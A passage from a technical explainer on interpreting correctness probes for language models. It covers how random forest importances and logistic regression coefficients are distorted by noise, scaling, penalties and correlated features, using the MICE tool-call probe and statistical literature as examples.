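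The dilution among copies explains how both things can be true. Neighbouring layers produce similar strings, so their similarities to the final call probably carry much of the same information and split the importance for it. Raw confidence is a single feature, so its importance isn't split in this way. In the table above, a feature far weaker than A scored almost three times as much as each of 31 copies of A. Raw confidence may still be a strong feature, but a ratio of three can't establish that it is a stronger signal than the layers combined. The lack of a pattern among the layers is equally hard to interpret, because we would expect flat bars both if no layer mattered and if many layers carried the same useful signal.

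The max_features setting limits how much importance raw confidence can receive. Each split considers a random 10 of the 32 features, so confidence is a candidate only 31% of the time. Even if the forest chose it every time it was a candidate, about 690 of the 1,000 trees would still split first on a layer similarity. Groups of similar features have an advantage because a signal shared by eight layers is available whenever any of the eight is a candidate, which happens at 97% of splits. If every split considered all 32 features, confidence might well be the first split in most trees, and its share of the importance could rise sharply. The scores would move closer to equality if each split considered only one feature. Published importances are therefore hard to compare unless the forests used the same setting.

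### Credit for fitting noise

Scikit-learn calculates the falls in impurity on the same answers it used to choose the splits. This inflates the falls, because training picks whichever cut-off best separates those particular answers.

The worked tree shows how large the effect can be. It stopped with 0.268 of impurity left in its final groups. Suppose the tree has already extracted all the signal there is, and that all of it came from raw confidence and the one layer. If the tree keeps splitting until every group is pure, the later splits will remove the remaining 0.268 and account for 64% of the total importance, though they only separate answers that differ by luck. That importance would be assigned to whichever features offered a convenient cut-off.

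Scornet proves the corresponding result for regression. In fully grown trees, the importances add up to the variance that the features explain plus the variance of the noise. Scornet advises never using the importances of a fully grown tree. The trees in the MICE forest are probably close to fully grown, because with 1,500 training calls most of their branches would become pure well before the twentieth level.

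This weakens the 91% estimate as evidence that the layers are useful. If all 32 features were pure noise with the same number of possible cut-offs, each would have about the same importance, and the 31 layers would hold 97% of the total. If only half of the total came from noise, spread evenly over the features, the layers would still hold about 85% of the importance that did not come from noise. Subramani and colleagues tested the value of the layers more directly by refitting the forest without some of them.

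One correction is to score each tree's splits on answers that the tree was not trained on. This doesn't require a separate test set, because each tree's random training sample leaves out about 37% of the answers, called its out-of-bag answers, or some 550 of the 1,500 in MICE. Recalculating the impurities on these answers is not quite enough, though. A split can never raise the average Gini impurity of the answers it is measured on, so even a worthless split usually scores slightly above zero.

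Mixing the two sets of answers solves this. Let p be the share correct among a node's training answers and q the share correct among its out-of-bag answers, and replace 2p(1 − p) with

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Suppose a split divides a node with half its answers correct into two equal groups, with 80% and 20% correct in training. The ordinary score is 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18. If both groups have 50% correct among the out-of-bag answers, the mixed impurity is 0.50 before and after the split, so the score is 0. If the out-of-bag shares are 70% and 30%, part of the training difference remains and the score is 0.12. If they are 40% and 60%, the difference is reversed and the score is −0.06. Because the score can be negative, positive and negative scores for a useless feature cancel on average.

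Scornet cites a method by Zhou and Hooker that uses held-out data for the same purpose, and also cites Li and colleagues, who find that irrelevant features gain more undeserved importance in deeper trees. Another option is to keep the trees shallow, with many answers in each final group. But the importances then describe the shallow forest, which is a different classifier from the probe in use if that probe has deep trees.

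### Features with many possible cut-offs

Noise does not spread evenly across features when some offer more ways to split than others. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues showed this with simulated data in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (2007). Each dataset had 120 examples, a yes-or-no label and five independent features. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

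In the first simulation, the label was a fair coin flip, so none of the five features could help predict it. Still, the average Gini importance was much higher for the continuous feature and the features with many categories. When Louppe repeated the experiment with 500 trees, the continuous feature and the one with 20 categories scored nearly three times as high as the binary one. The importances added up to 1 bit, the full uncertainty of the label, although the features contained no information about it.

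In the second simulation, the binary feature did predict the label. At the strongest setting, the chance of a positive label was 30% for one of its values and 70% for the other. Its average Gini importance was only slightly higher than when it had no relation to the label, and the score failed to identify it as predictive.

Strobl and colleagues explain this as a problem of multiple testing. A binary feature allows one split, a feature with four unordered categories allows seven, and one with 20 allows more than half a million. A continuous feature with 120 different values allows 119. The more splits the procedure tries, the better the best one will look by chance. Sampling with replacement makes this worse because repeating some examples and omitting others exaggerates accidental associations, especially for features with many categories. Sampling without replacement removes this second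 effect, but a larger dataset does not.

Louppe disputes that the search for a good split is the main cause, in a chapter marked as exploratory. The bias also appears in trees that choose features and cut-offs at random, where there is no search. Small groups are enough to produce it. If a worthless feature has v values and the tree makes a branch for each, the information it appears to have about a yes-or-no label in a node of n examples averages about

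(v − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits.

For 120 examples, this is 0.006 bits with two values and 0.114 bits with twenty. The spurious gain grows as the nodes shrink, so the deepest splits are the least trustworthy. The two explanations are compatible, and scoring splits on unseen answers addresses both, because neither a lucky search nor a small group gives a split any advantage on those answers.

Strobl and colleagues recommend a different kind of forest, which chooses the feature for each split by a significance test that allows for the number of categories, and which samples without replacement. They judged it by permutation importance because its trees do not use the Gini criterion. At the strongest setting, it ranked the informative feature first in 99% of the runs, compared with 92–96% for versions of the standard forest. At the weakest, the figures were 37% and 19–24%. Its error rate at the strongest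 setting was also lower, at 34% instead of 40%, so the standard forest's preference for features with many cut-offs had also reduced accuracy. The new forest took longer to train, at about 5 seconds without replacement on a dataset of 876 examples, compared with about a fifth of a second for the standard one.

This bias can hardly explain the MICE ranking, because raw confidence and the 31 similarities are all continuous, and Strobl and colleagues say that their findings do not affect comparisons among continuous features. It is a greater concern for the logit-lens summaries of Liu and colleagues, which combine continuous entropies with a yes-or-no feature for whether a token belongs to the most probable set. The bias lowers the binary feature's importance, so a low rank is weak evidence against it. Similarly, if an engineer added a flag such as "the request contains a date" to the MICE features,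 a low Gini importance for the flag could simply mean that it has only one cut-off.

### When the score is a valid decomposition

Scornet also proves a positive result, and for the kind of tree that people actually use. Suppose the target is a number that equals a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, plus random noise:

Y = m₁(X₁) + m₂(X₂) + … + m_d(X_d) + ε.

If the features are independent and uniformly distributed, each feature's importance approaches the variance of its own effect, given enough data and a large enough limit on tree depth. In a linear model with coefficients of 2 and 1, for example, the importances approach a ratio of 4 to 1. Since the effects are independent, their variances add up to the total explained variance. This is the only sensible way to divide that total, and every tree gives the same division.

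Correctness probes do not meet these conditions. They classify answers as right or wrong, and Scornet writes that extending the result to classification is not straightforward, because the additive model has no equivalent there. Their features are also far from independent. Scornet illustrates the problem with a target of X₁ + X₂ + αX₃ plus noise, where X₁ and X₂ are positively correlated and X₃ is independent of both. The combined importance of X₁ and X₂ still approaches a fixed value, but each feature's share of it depends on the tree.

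With a correlation of 0.94, the combined importance of X₁ and X₂ is 0.323. One valid tree splits on X₁ until the two features can no longer be distinguished, which gives X₁ 98% of this importance. An equally good tree does the same with X₂ and leaves X₁ with 2%. Averaging over many trees with randomly chosen candidate features should even out the shares, which is why Scornet recommends many shallow trees even where one would predict well enough. The correlated pair also has an advantage at the root, because a split on X₁ sorts the examples by X₂ as well and is credited with the effect of both. X₃ needs a coefficient of more than 2 to be chosen there ahead of X₁ and X₂, whose coefficients are 1.

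Interactions cause a similar ambiguity. When the target is a product of the features instead of a sum, a tree can split on any of them first, and the feature it splits on second may get the larger importance.

Uneven correlations between features can even give the highest importance to features that have no effect on the target. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) simulated 1,000 observations of five features. The target was X₁ + X₂ plus noise, so the other three features had no effect on it. Each forest considered two features at a split, and they averaged the importances over 1,000 simulations. X₁ and X₂ scored highest when the features were independent, and also when every pair had a correlation of 0.8. When they lowered the correlation between X₁ and X₂ to 0.5 and kept all the others at 0.8, the three features with no effect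 scored highest.

The correlations with the target explain why. In the last case, X₁ has a correlation of 0.75 with the target, while each of the three others has a correlation of 0.80, because it is correlated with both X₁ and X₂ and so approximates their sum. Individually, the features without an effect are therefore the better predictors. In a large sample, the first split uses one of them unless the two candidates are X₁ and X₂, which happens one time in ten. When all the correlations between features were 0.8, the order was reversed, with a correlation with the target of 0.84 for X₁ and 0.75 for the three others.

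This ranking is correct as a ranking by association with the target, but it misleads a reader who wants to know which features add information, since all three features are redundant once X₁ and X₂ are known. Fröhlich and colleagues propose reweighting the examples at each node to remove a candidate feature's correlation with the other features before the tree evaluates it. Stronger reweighting separates the features better but reduces the effective sample size, which makes the predictions worse.

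A language model's layers could easily produce such a pattern. A layer's similarity score probably resembles the scores of the layers just before and after it more than those two scores resemble each other. The middle layer can then have the highest importance of the three even if it adds no information that its neighbours lack. A peak at layer 25 would therefore be poor evidence that the signal originates there.

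## Reading the coefficients of a logistic regression

Unlike a forest's importances, the coefficients of a logistic regression each have a sign and a unit. The sign gives the direction of the feature's effect on the prediction, and the unit lets the reader work out how far a given change in the feature would move the probability. But the size of a coefficient also depends on how the feature is measured, on the penalty and on which other features are in the probe.

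### What a coefficient means

In vector notation the probe is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w·x.

If two answers differ by one unit in feature j and agree on all the others, their log-odds differ by wⱼ, so the answer with the larger value of feature j has exp(wⱼ) times the odds of the other. The change in probability depends on the starting probability. With a coefficient of 0.7, a one-unit increase roughly doubles the odds, which raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.67 but raises one of 0.90 only to 0.95.

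The condition that the answers agree on all the other features is hard to meet. For the similarity at layer 25 in MICE, two tool calls must have the same raw confidence and the same similarity at 30 other layers, including layers 24 and 26. Suppose the layer 25 similarity has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the other features linearly predict 95% of its variance. With those features held fixed, its standard deviation is only about 0.05 × √0.05 ≈ 0.011. A change of 0.05 in this feature alone is about 4.5 times that, so the data contain almost no examples of it.

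scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* fits a wage model to data on 534 workers from a 1985 US survey. Older workers earn more on average, yet the coefficient on age is negative, while those on education and experience are positive. In the five records that the guide prints, experience equals age minus years of schooling minus six. If that holds throughout, the coefficient on age compares workers a year apart in age with the same schooling and experience, and the data contain no such pair.

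### Putting the features on one scale

A coefficient is an effect per unit, so a feature that varies over a narrow range needs a large coefficient to have any influence. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation gives the effect of a typical change. In this made-up example, the order reverses:

| Feature | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Change in log-odds per standard deviation | Odds multiplied by |
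|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Similarity at one layer | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.65 |

Scaling also changes the ranking in the wage model. Not belonging to a union has the largest raw coefficient in absolute value (−0.117), compared with 0.035 for a year of experience. But experience has a standard deviation of about 12 years, so its scaled coefficient is roughly 0.43, compared with an absolute value of 0.05 for union membership.

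The meaning of a coefficient also depends on the units of the model's output. Scikit-learn describes these coefficients in dollars per hour, but the model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage. The age coefficient of −0.031 therefore means that the wage is about 7% lower per year, not three cents lower. A reader of a correctness probe could make a similar mistake by taking a coefficient of 0.5 to mean 50 percentage points.

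### How penalties change the coefficients

Without a penalty, training minimises the total of −log(probability given to the true label) over the training answers. An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)Σwⱼ² to this total and an L1 penalty adds λΣ|wⱼ|, where λ sets the strength. For a feature unrelated to the others, a standard approximation shows what each penalty does. Let w₀ be the coefficient without a penalty, and let

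a = n · v · s²,

where n is the number of training answers, v is the average of p(1 − p) and s is the feature's standard deviation. The larger a is, the faster the fit worsens as the coefficient moves away from w₀. The L2 penalty changes the coefficient to

w = w₀ · a / (a + λ),

so it shrinks by a fixed proportion but doesn't reach zero. The L1 penalty moves it towards zero by λ/a, and sets it to exactly zero if w₀ is smaller than that in size.

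Because a contains s², both penalties fall most heavily on features with a narrow range. With 1,500 training answers and v = 0.2, an L2 penalty has these effects:

| Feature | Standard deviation | a | Share of w₀ kept at λ = 0.5 | Share of w₀ kept at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.3 | 27 | 98% | 93% |
| Similarity at one layer | 0.05 | 0.75 | 60% | 27% |
| Either one, standardised before training | 1 | 300 | 99.8% | 99.3% |

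Suppose both features have a true coefficient of 0.5 log-odds per standard deviation. At λ = 2, an unstandardised fit followed by the scaling described above gives 0.47 for confidence and 0.14 for the similarity. Rescaling afterwards can't undo the uneven shrinkage, so the features need to be standardised before training.

A reader also needs to know the penalty's type and strength, and the strength is easy to misreport. In scikit-learn's logistic regression, the setting C is the inverse of the strength, so C = 2 corresponds to λ = 0.5 in the formula above. A reported "strength of 2" could therefore mean λ = 2 or C = 2, and so refer to either column of the table.

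When features are correlated, the penalty can change the signs of their coefficients as well as the sizes. In the wage model, an L2 penalty chosen by cross-validation made the coefficients on age and experience both positive, with predictions about as good as before. An L1 penalty removed one of the two features. According to the scikit-learn documentation, a feature with a coefficient of zero may still be related to the outcome, because the L1 penalty removes features that add little information beyond what the others provide.

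### Intervals and signs

Statistical software often prints a standard error for each coefficient, but the usual formula assumes the model was fitted without a penalty. A more direct method is to refit the probe on resampled data, standardising again each time, and see how much each coefficient varies. Scikit-learn's guide does this with five-fold cross-validation repeated five times, which gives 25 sets of coefficients. Within one repetition, any two training sets share three-quarters of their examples, so the spread is only a rough estimate of the uncertainty.

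A bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size with replacement, is better suited to intervals. It should resample whole groups when examples within a group resemble one another. Kirin calculated intervals for a probe's performance by resampling questions instead of answers, because each question had several answers. Coefficients need the same treatment. In MICE, resampling whole programming interfaces would show how much the weights depend on the particular tools.

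A coefficient's sign is not worth interpreting if its interval includes zero. A clear sign that is the opposite of the feature's association with correctness on its own is not necessarily an error, because the probe may be using the feature to correct another one, as with age and experience.

### Why coefficients from different probes are hard to compare

In logistic regression, the coefficient on confidence can change when other features are added, even if those features are unrelated to confidence. If an engineer fits a probe on raw confidence alone and then adds the layer similarities, a fall in the coefficient may therefore not be the part that the layers explain, although it is common to interpret the change this way in linear regression.

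Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, explains this by imagining a continuous score behind each yes-or-no outcome. The score is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and the outcome is yes when the score is above zero. Nobody observes the score, so its scale is arbitrary, and logistic regression sets the scale by fixing the variance of the noise at 3.29. If the model leaves out a useful feature, the effect of that feature becomes part of the noise. The noise still has to have a variance of 3.29, so the whole scale shrinks, and the remaining coefficients shrink with it. For an omitted feature x₂ that is unrelated to x₁, the coefficient on x₁ becomes approximately

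b₁ = β₁ · √3.29 / √(3.29 + β₂² · var(x₂)).

Mood checked this with 1,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 cases each. The true coefficient on x₁ was always 1 and both features had a variance of 1. Leaving out x₂ reduced the average estimate to 0.95 when the coefficient on x₂ was 0.5, to 0.84 when it was 1, and to 0.61 when it was 2.

The effect can be much larger. *Making apples from oranges*, an article on medical statistics, describes a randomised treatment that multiplies each patient's odds of an event by 10, with a second variable, spread evenly from −10 to 10, added to the log-odds. The treatment raises the average probability of the event from 0.50 to about 0.62, so a model that omits the second variable gives an odds ratio of only 1.6. Both ratios are correct, because the first compares patients with the same value of the second variable, while the other compares the treated and untreated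 groups as a whole.

Sometimes adding a feature doesn't change the coefficient. In the example with features A and C, the coefficient on A is 2.20 whether or not C is in the probe. A and C are correlated because both depend on the label, so A's coefficient absorbs part of C's effect when C is missing, and this exactly offsets the shrinkage. C still improves the AUROC, so an unchanged coefficient doesn't prove that the added feature is useless.

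Karlson, Holm and Breen (2009), in *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit*, make the comparison by including in the smaller model the part of the added features that the original feature does not linearly predict. Both models then fit equally well and have the same scale, so any difference between the original feature's coefficients comes from its overlap with the added features. Buis (2015), in *Logistic regression*, replied to Mood that researchers "often can do" what they think they can. The dispute matters little for reading a single probe, since the coefficients correctly describe that probe's own function. Mood also notes that omitting unrelated variables doesn't affect the signs of the coefficients or their relative sizes within one model.

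Comparing coefficients between language models has the same problem. If the coefficient on raw confidence is 3 for one model and 2 for another, confidence may be a better signal of correctness in the first, or the second model's errors may be harder to predict from the probe's features.

### The MICE coefficients

Subramani and colleagues plotted the 32 coefficients of their logistic regression for Llama 3 8B. Raw confidence had about twice the weight of any other feature. They saw no other obvious pattern and said that the weights might be underdetermined.

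The paper does not mention standardising the features, and scikit-learn's logistic regression does not standardise them by default. If the features were standardised, a ratio of 2 means that a typical change in confidence moves the log-odds about twice as far as a typical change in another feature. If they were not, the relative effect also depends on the features' standard deviations. With the made-up standard deviations of 0.3 for confidence and 0.05 for the other feature, a ratio of 2 between raw coefficients becomes a ratio of 12 per standard deviation.

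BERTScore values may well have a narrow range. Release notes for the BERTScore software, reproduced by PyUp, describe the range as "exceedingly small" with RoBERTa models, and good and bad texts get very similar scores. MICE used a DeBERTa model and compared much stranger strings, so its range could be wider. If its range was narrow and the features were unstandardised, the penalty also shrank the layer coefficients. The earlier table implies that, at λ = 2, this shrinkage could account for a factor of 3.4 in the ratio of 12 if the layers were unrelated. When layers move together, the penalty affects their shared signal less and the differences between them more.

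The lack of a pattern across layers is uncertain for the same reason. Similarity to the final call tends to rise with depth, and its spread may change too. If the spread does change, equal raw coefficients would not mean equal influence, and a real trend in influence might not show up in the plot.

Even with standardised features, the ratio would not show whether confidence outweighs the layers combined. Suppose confidence has a coefficient of 0.2 and each of ten layers has a coefficient of magnitude 0.1, with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of layers. If all ten layer coefficients are positive, the layers' combined contribution to the log-odds has a standard deviation of 0.95, nearly five times that of confidence. If five are positive and five negative, their contributions mostly cancel, and the standard deviation is 0.1. To compare groups, a reader should therefore add up each group's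 part of w·x for every answer and compare the standard deviations of the totals.

The model also treats the log-odds as linear in confidence, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much to the log-odds as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9, although the difference in accuracy may not be the same. Subramani and colleagues suggest that calibrated confidence might have worked even better as a feature. Calibrating confidence could also change its coefficient.

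These uncertainties make it hard to compare the ratio of two between the coefficients with the ratio of three between the forest's importances. The ratios are also on different scales. In Scornet's linear setting with independent features, a ratio of two between standardised coefficients corresponds to a ratio of four between importances.

### Carrying weights back to the hidden state

Probes on raw hidden states often standardise each coordinate and then apply principal component analysis (PCA) before the regression. PCA replaces the coordinates with a smaller number of weighted sums, called components, chosen to keep as much of the variance as possible. The regression then has one coefficient per component, and the reader has to convert these into weights on the original coordinates.

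Let μⱼ and sⱼ be the mean and standard deviation of coordinate j, let V be the matrix whose columns define the components, and let β be the fitted coefficients. The weights on the standardised coordinates are

u = Vβ,

and the weights and constant for the original hidden state are

wⱼ = uⱼ / sⱼ and b′ = b − Σ uⱼμⱼ / sⱼ.

If the software also rescales each component to unit variance, each entry of β must first be divided by its component's standard deviation. As a check, b′ + w·x should reproduce the probe's log-odds for every answer.

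Suppose a single component weights two standardised coordinates by 0.8 and 0.6 and has a coefficient of 1.5. Then u is (1.2, 0.9). If the coordinates have standard deviations of 0.1 and 3, w is (12, 0.3). The first entry of w is 40 times the second, but a change of one standard deviation in either coordinate has a similar effect. Weight sizes are therefore best compared using u, while w gives the probe's direction in the model's own space.

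PCA also limits which weights are possible. Kirin worked with 24,576 hidden-state numbers per answer, and one of the probes kept only 16 components. That probe's fitted weights on the standardised coordinates must be a linear combination of 16 fixed vectors, however large the training set is. PCA computes these vectors without using the labels, so it can discard a low-variance signal before the regression is fitted.

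Kirin found an example of this in some earlier probes, which combined the hidden states with a handful of surface features, such as answer length and token probabilities, and compressed everything together. On the first 170 logic questions, the surface features received 0.011% of the weight. Little of them remained after compression for the regression to use, so the small weight didn't show that they were useless. In later tests, Kirin compressed only the hidden states and added the other features afterwards. On 1,164 harder questions, the AUROC was 0.683 for hidden states alone and 0.734 with token probabilities and facts about the question included.

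### Ranking neurons by weight

Even after the conversion, a single coordinate has no obvious meaning, because the axes of a hidden state are largely arbitrary. Apart from some details of normalisation, an engineer could rotate the space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a language model with the same outputs. Coordinate 2,117 would then be a mixture of the old coordinates. An L2-penalised probe trained on the rotated vectors, without standardising them, would make the same predictions with different individual weights.

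Researchers have nevertheless tried to use a probe's weights to find important coordinates, which they called neurons. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regressions with both L1 and L2 penalties to predict properties such as a word's part of speech. They ranked neurons by absolute weight and found that switching off the top-ranked neurons hurt the classifier more than switching off the bottom-ranked ones.

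Antverg and Belinkov (2022) criticised this approach in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. If the same probe both ranks the neurons and tests the ranking, a good score may be due to the probe rather than the ranking. They also showed that the neurons that encode a property are not necessarily the ones the language model uses. Both objections apply to a list of top coordinates from a correctness probe. The list also depends on how the coordinates are scaled, as the example with weights of 12 and 0.3 shows.

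### Decoding the weights into words

Another approach treats the whole weight vector as a direction. The vector has as many entries as the hidden state, so the logit lens can score every token against it, and the reader looks at the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. If a correctness probe relied on the model's tendency to write words of doubt, those words might be among the lowest-scoring.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, tried this on a related kind of probe. They studied five reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before answering a mathematics problem. Their probes predicted whether a step was important or could be removed without preventing the model from reaching the correct answer. The main probe, a small neural network that reads all layers, was right at least 80% of the time on balanced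 data. Because this network has no single weight vector, they decoded a linear version with a separate vector for each layer.

Nikankin and colleagues found no meaningful tokens for any model, dataset or layer. In the results they print, the top tokens at layer 19 include "Haarlem", "Hughes" and "Cartoon", and those at layer 23 are mostly three-digit numbers. The researchers suggest that the probes do not work through directions that correspond to readable words.

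This seems the most likely explanation, but there are others. The logit lens often produces nonsense at early layers even from real hidden states, though that would not explain the failure at later ones. A probe's weights also reflect how it cancels noise, and a direction that cancels noise may not correspond to anything the model would write. Failing to find words doesn't mean the probe is inaccurate.

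Finding plausible words among the probe's top tokens would not be strong evidence, because the output matrix gives a list of top tokens for any vector, even a random one, and a reader who expects signs of doubt may find them among a few dozen fragments. A fair test would mix the probe's list with lists decoded from many random vectors of the same length as the probe's vector, then ask someone who doesn't know which is which to pick out the probe's list.

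## Why correlated features leave the weights underdetermined

Subramani and colleagues suspected that the MICE weights were underdetermined but did not test this. When a probe has more features than training answers, there are always ways to change its weights that leave every prediction on the training data unchanged. When features are strongly correlated, some changes to the weights affect the predictions too little to matter.

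### Changes that leave every prediction the same

Let X be a table of the training data, with one row for each answer and one column for each feature. The probe's log-odds are Xw plus the constant. If v is a list of weight changes for which Xv = 0, then

X(w + v) = Xw + Xv = Xw,

so w and w + v give every training answer the same probability. The same is true of w + 2v and w − 100v, so the alternatives need not be anywhere near the original weights.

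In the wage model from scikit-learn's guide, the weights are underdetermined if experience equals age minus schooling minus six for every worker. Raising the coefficient on age by t and lowering those on schooling and experience by t raises every worker's score by t × (age − schooling − experience) = 6t, and lowering the constant by 6t cancels the rise. With t = 0.031, the age coefficient goes from −0.031 to zero without changing any predicted wage.

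The number of independent directions for v is the number of features minus the rank of X, and the rank cannot exceed the number of answers. A hidden state in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 coordinates, so training a probe on 1,500 answers leaves at least 4,096 − 1,500 = 2,596 dimensions of the weights undetermined by the data. If the 1,500 hidden states are linearly independent, some w reproduces any given list of scores exactly, so a probe can fit even random labels without error.

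Adding data reduces this kind of freedom. A new hidden state usually has a part that no combination of the training states can reproduce, so w and w + v score it differently, and held-out answers can show which is better. But exact copies such as features A and B also match on new answers, so a larger dataset of the same kind would not help.

### Features that are almost copies

Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of r = 0.98 and each has a weight of 1. Moving all the weight to the first feature gives (2, 0) and changes the score by x₁ − x₂. This change has a standard deviation of 0.2 (variance 2 − 2r = 0.04), compared with 1.99 for the original score, x₁ + x₂ (variance 2 + 2r = 3.96). The old and new scores have a correlation of 3.96 / (1.99 × 2) ≈ 0.995.

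If (1, 1) are the true weights and half the answers are correct, the move lowers the AUROC only slightly, from roughly 0.850 to 0.848. But a reader would conclude from the first probe that the features matter equally and from the second that x₂ is irrelevant.

The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how much this affects the estimate of one coefficient. For feature j it is

VIFⱼ = 1 / (1 − R²ⱼ),

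where R²ⱼ is the share of the feature's variance that the other features linearly predict. With two features, R² is the squared correlation, so the VIF here is 1 / (1 − 0.9604) ≈ 25. For an unpenalised logistic regression on n answers with standardised features, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly

SE(wⱼ) ≈ √( VIFⱼ / (n·k) ),

where k is the average of p(1 − p). With 1,500 answers and k = 0.15, which suits scores as spread out as these, the standard error is 0.07 for uncorrelated features and 0.34 for this pair, five times as large.

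Pairwise correlations can fail to reveal collinearity. If x₃ is the sum of two independent features with equal variance, its correlation with each is only 0.71, but together they predict it perfectly, so its variance inflation factor (VIF) is infinite. Pairwise correlations also understate collinearity in chains of features. Suppose each layer's similarity score has a correlation of 0.98 with the next layer's, and layers further apart are related only through those between them. The first and last layers then have a VIF of about 25, while every layer in between has a VIF of about 50 because the layers on both sides help predict it.

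### How the fitting method chooses among the alternatives

When the data don't determine a single set of weights, software still returns one, and which one depends on the penalty or the optimisation procedure.

An L2 penalty spreads weight evenly over identical features. If the weights on m identical features must sum to c, the sum of their squares is smallest when each weight is c/m. For A and B, weights of 1.10 and 1.10 give a sum of squares of 2.42, whereas 2.20 and 0 give 4.84. The penalty also sets the weights to zero along all 2,596 free directions of the hidden-state probe, because any weight there would add to the penalty without improving the fit.

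The L1 penalty is 2.20 for either division of the weight between A and B, so it does not determine how weight is split between exact copies, and the result depends on the algorithm. With near-copies, an L1 penalty tends to keep the feature that predicts slightly better in the sample and set the weights of the others to zero. In another sample, a different feature may predict better and be kept instead.

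Without a penalty on the weights, a probe that can separate the two classes perfectly has no best finite weights. Once it separates them, doubling the weights makes every correct label more probable, so training can keep increasing them indefinitely. Their direction still converges. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that as the penalty vanishes, a logistic probe on separable data tends towards the maximum-margin direction, which is perpendicular to the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. Those examples fix the boundary, so relabelling or removing one of them can change the direction of the whole weight vector.

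Sadeghi and Becker study how the strength of regularisation changes a direction, using a family of probes with the formula

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes and Σ is the covariance within a class. A very large λ gives the mean difference itself. If Σ has an inverse, reducing λ to zero gives the Fisher discriminant, which corrects the mean difference for the way features vary together. These are not fitted logistic regressions, but they show how much a penalty can matter.

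For example, suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.98 within each class, and the class means differ by 1 on the first feature and 0.9 on the second. With λ = 0, the weights are about 2.98 and −2.02. With λ = 1, they are 0.37 and 0.27. The second weight changes sign at λ ≈ 0.09, so a reader can't interpret its sign without knowing λ. The AUROC falls only from 0.78 to 0.75 as λ rises from 0 to 1.

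The same λ can also have a strong effect in one language model and a negligible effect in another. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model.

An L2-penalised logistic regression has exactly one solution, so running it again from another starting point gives the same weights. The solution is unique because the penalty ranks the possible weights, and a different penalty would rank them differently. Getting the same weights on every run therefore doesn't show that the data identify them.

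### Sampling noise and equally good probes

Refitting on new samples does not always reveal alternative weights. An L2-penalised probe would split the weight equally between A and B in every sample, so the two coefficients would look very stable, although any other split would predict just as well. Resampling measures how much the results of one fitting procedure vary. The range of weights that predict well depends on the problem rather than the procedure, and it can be much wider.

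Many different models can have about the same error. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one incident. With 30 variables there are about 140,000 possible five-variable regressions, and many of them usually have errors within 1% of the best. Breiman gives three such equations as an example. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, and its coefficient is −0.6 in the first and −13.2 in the third.

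Breiman also re-examined a dataset of 155 hepatitis patients and 19 variables. An earlier analysis had picked out four variables as important. When Diaconis and Efron repeated the selection on 500 bootstrap samples, none of the four was chosen more than 60% of the time, and they concluded that the original list could not be taken seriously. Breiman's random forest identified two highly correlated variables, numbers 12 and 17, as important. A forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%, and using both did not lower it. One or the other had been selected in seven of the ten bootstrap samples that Diaconis and Efron printed.

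So the variable used varied between samples, but most samples needed one of the pair. The two were not perfect substitutes, since a logistic regression had an error rate of 15.7% with variable 12 alone and 19.3% with variable 17 alone. The full logistic regression was a poor guide to the importance of either, because its two largest coefficients, relative to their uncertainty, belonged to other variables. A regression on just those two had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than the 20.6% from predicting that every patient would survive.

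Breiman's remedy was to average many models, which makes the result more stable and often more accurate. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, object that this may only move the problem, because there may also be many different averages that fit well. They propose studying the whole set of good models instead. The set contains every model of a chosen type whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. For each model in it, they express permutation importance as a ratio, which they call reliance:

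reliance = loss with the feature's values switched between examples / ordinary loss.

A value of 1 means that a model does not rely on the feature. The paper then reports the lowest and highest reliance in the set of good models. If even the highest value is low, an engineer can drop the feature with little loss in performance. If the lowest value is high, every good model relies heavily on the feature.

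Fisher and colleagues derive a formula for how much a linear model relies on a feature under squared error. The table gives the formula's values for the two features with a correlation of 0.98, where the target is x₁ + x₂ plus noise with variance 1.

| Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Squared error | Reliance on x₁ | Reliance on x₂ | Reliance on the pair, switched together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 8.9 |
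| 2 and 0 | 1.04 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| 0 and 2 | 1.04 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

If we accept a 4% increase in error, reliance on x₁ can be anywhere from 1 to at least 8.6, while reliance on the pair hardly changes. Fisher and colleagues say that correlated predictors are a common cause of wide ranges. They also define a version of reliance that counts only the information a feature does not share with the others.

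The same approximation that gives the standard error of a logistic coefficient also gives its range over the good models. If the average log loss may rise by ε, a standardised coefficient can move by about

± √( 2ε·VIFⱼ / k ).

With k = 0.15 and ε = 0.003, this range is ±0.2 for uncorrelated features and ±1.0 for the correlated pair, which is the size of the move from (1, 1) to (2, 0). Correlation widens the range and the standard error by the same factor, but only the standard error depends on n. With 150 answers, (2, 0) is about one standard error from (1, 1), so the sample could easily have produced either. With 1,500 answers, the distance is about three standard errors, and a significance test would reject (2, 0). An engineer who cares only about predictions would still have no reason to prefer one probe to the other.

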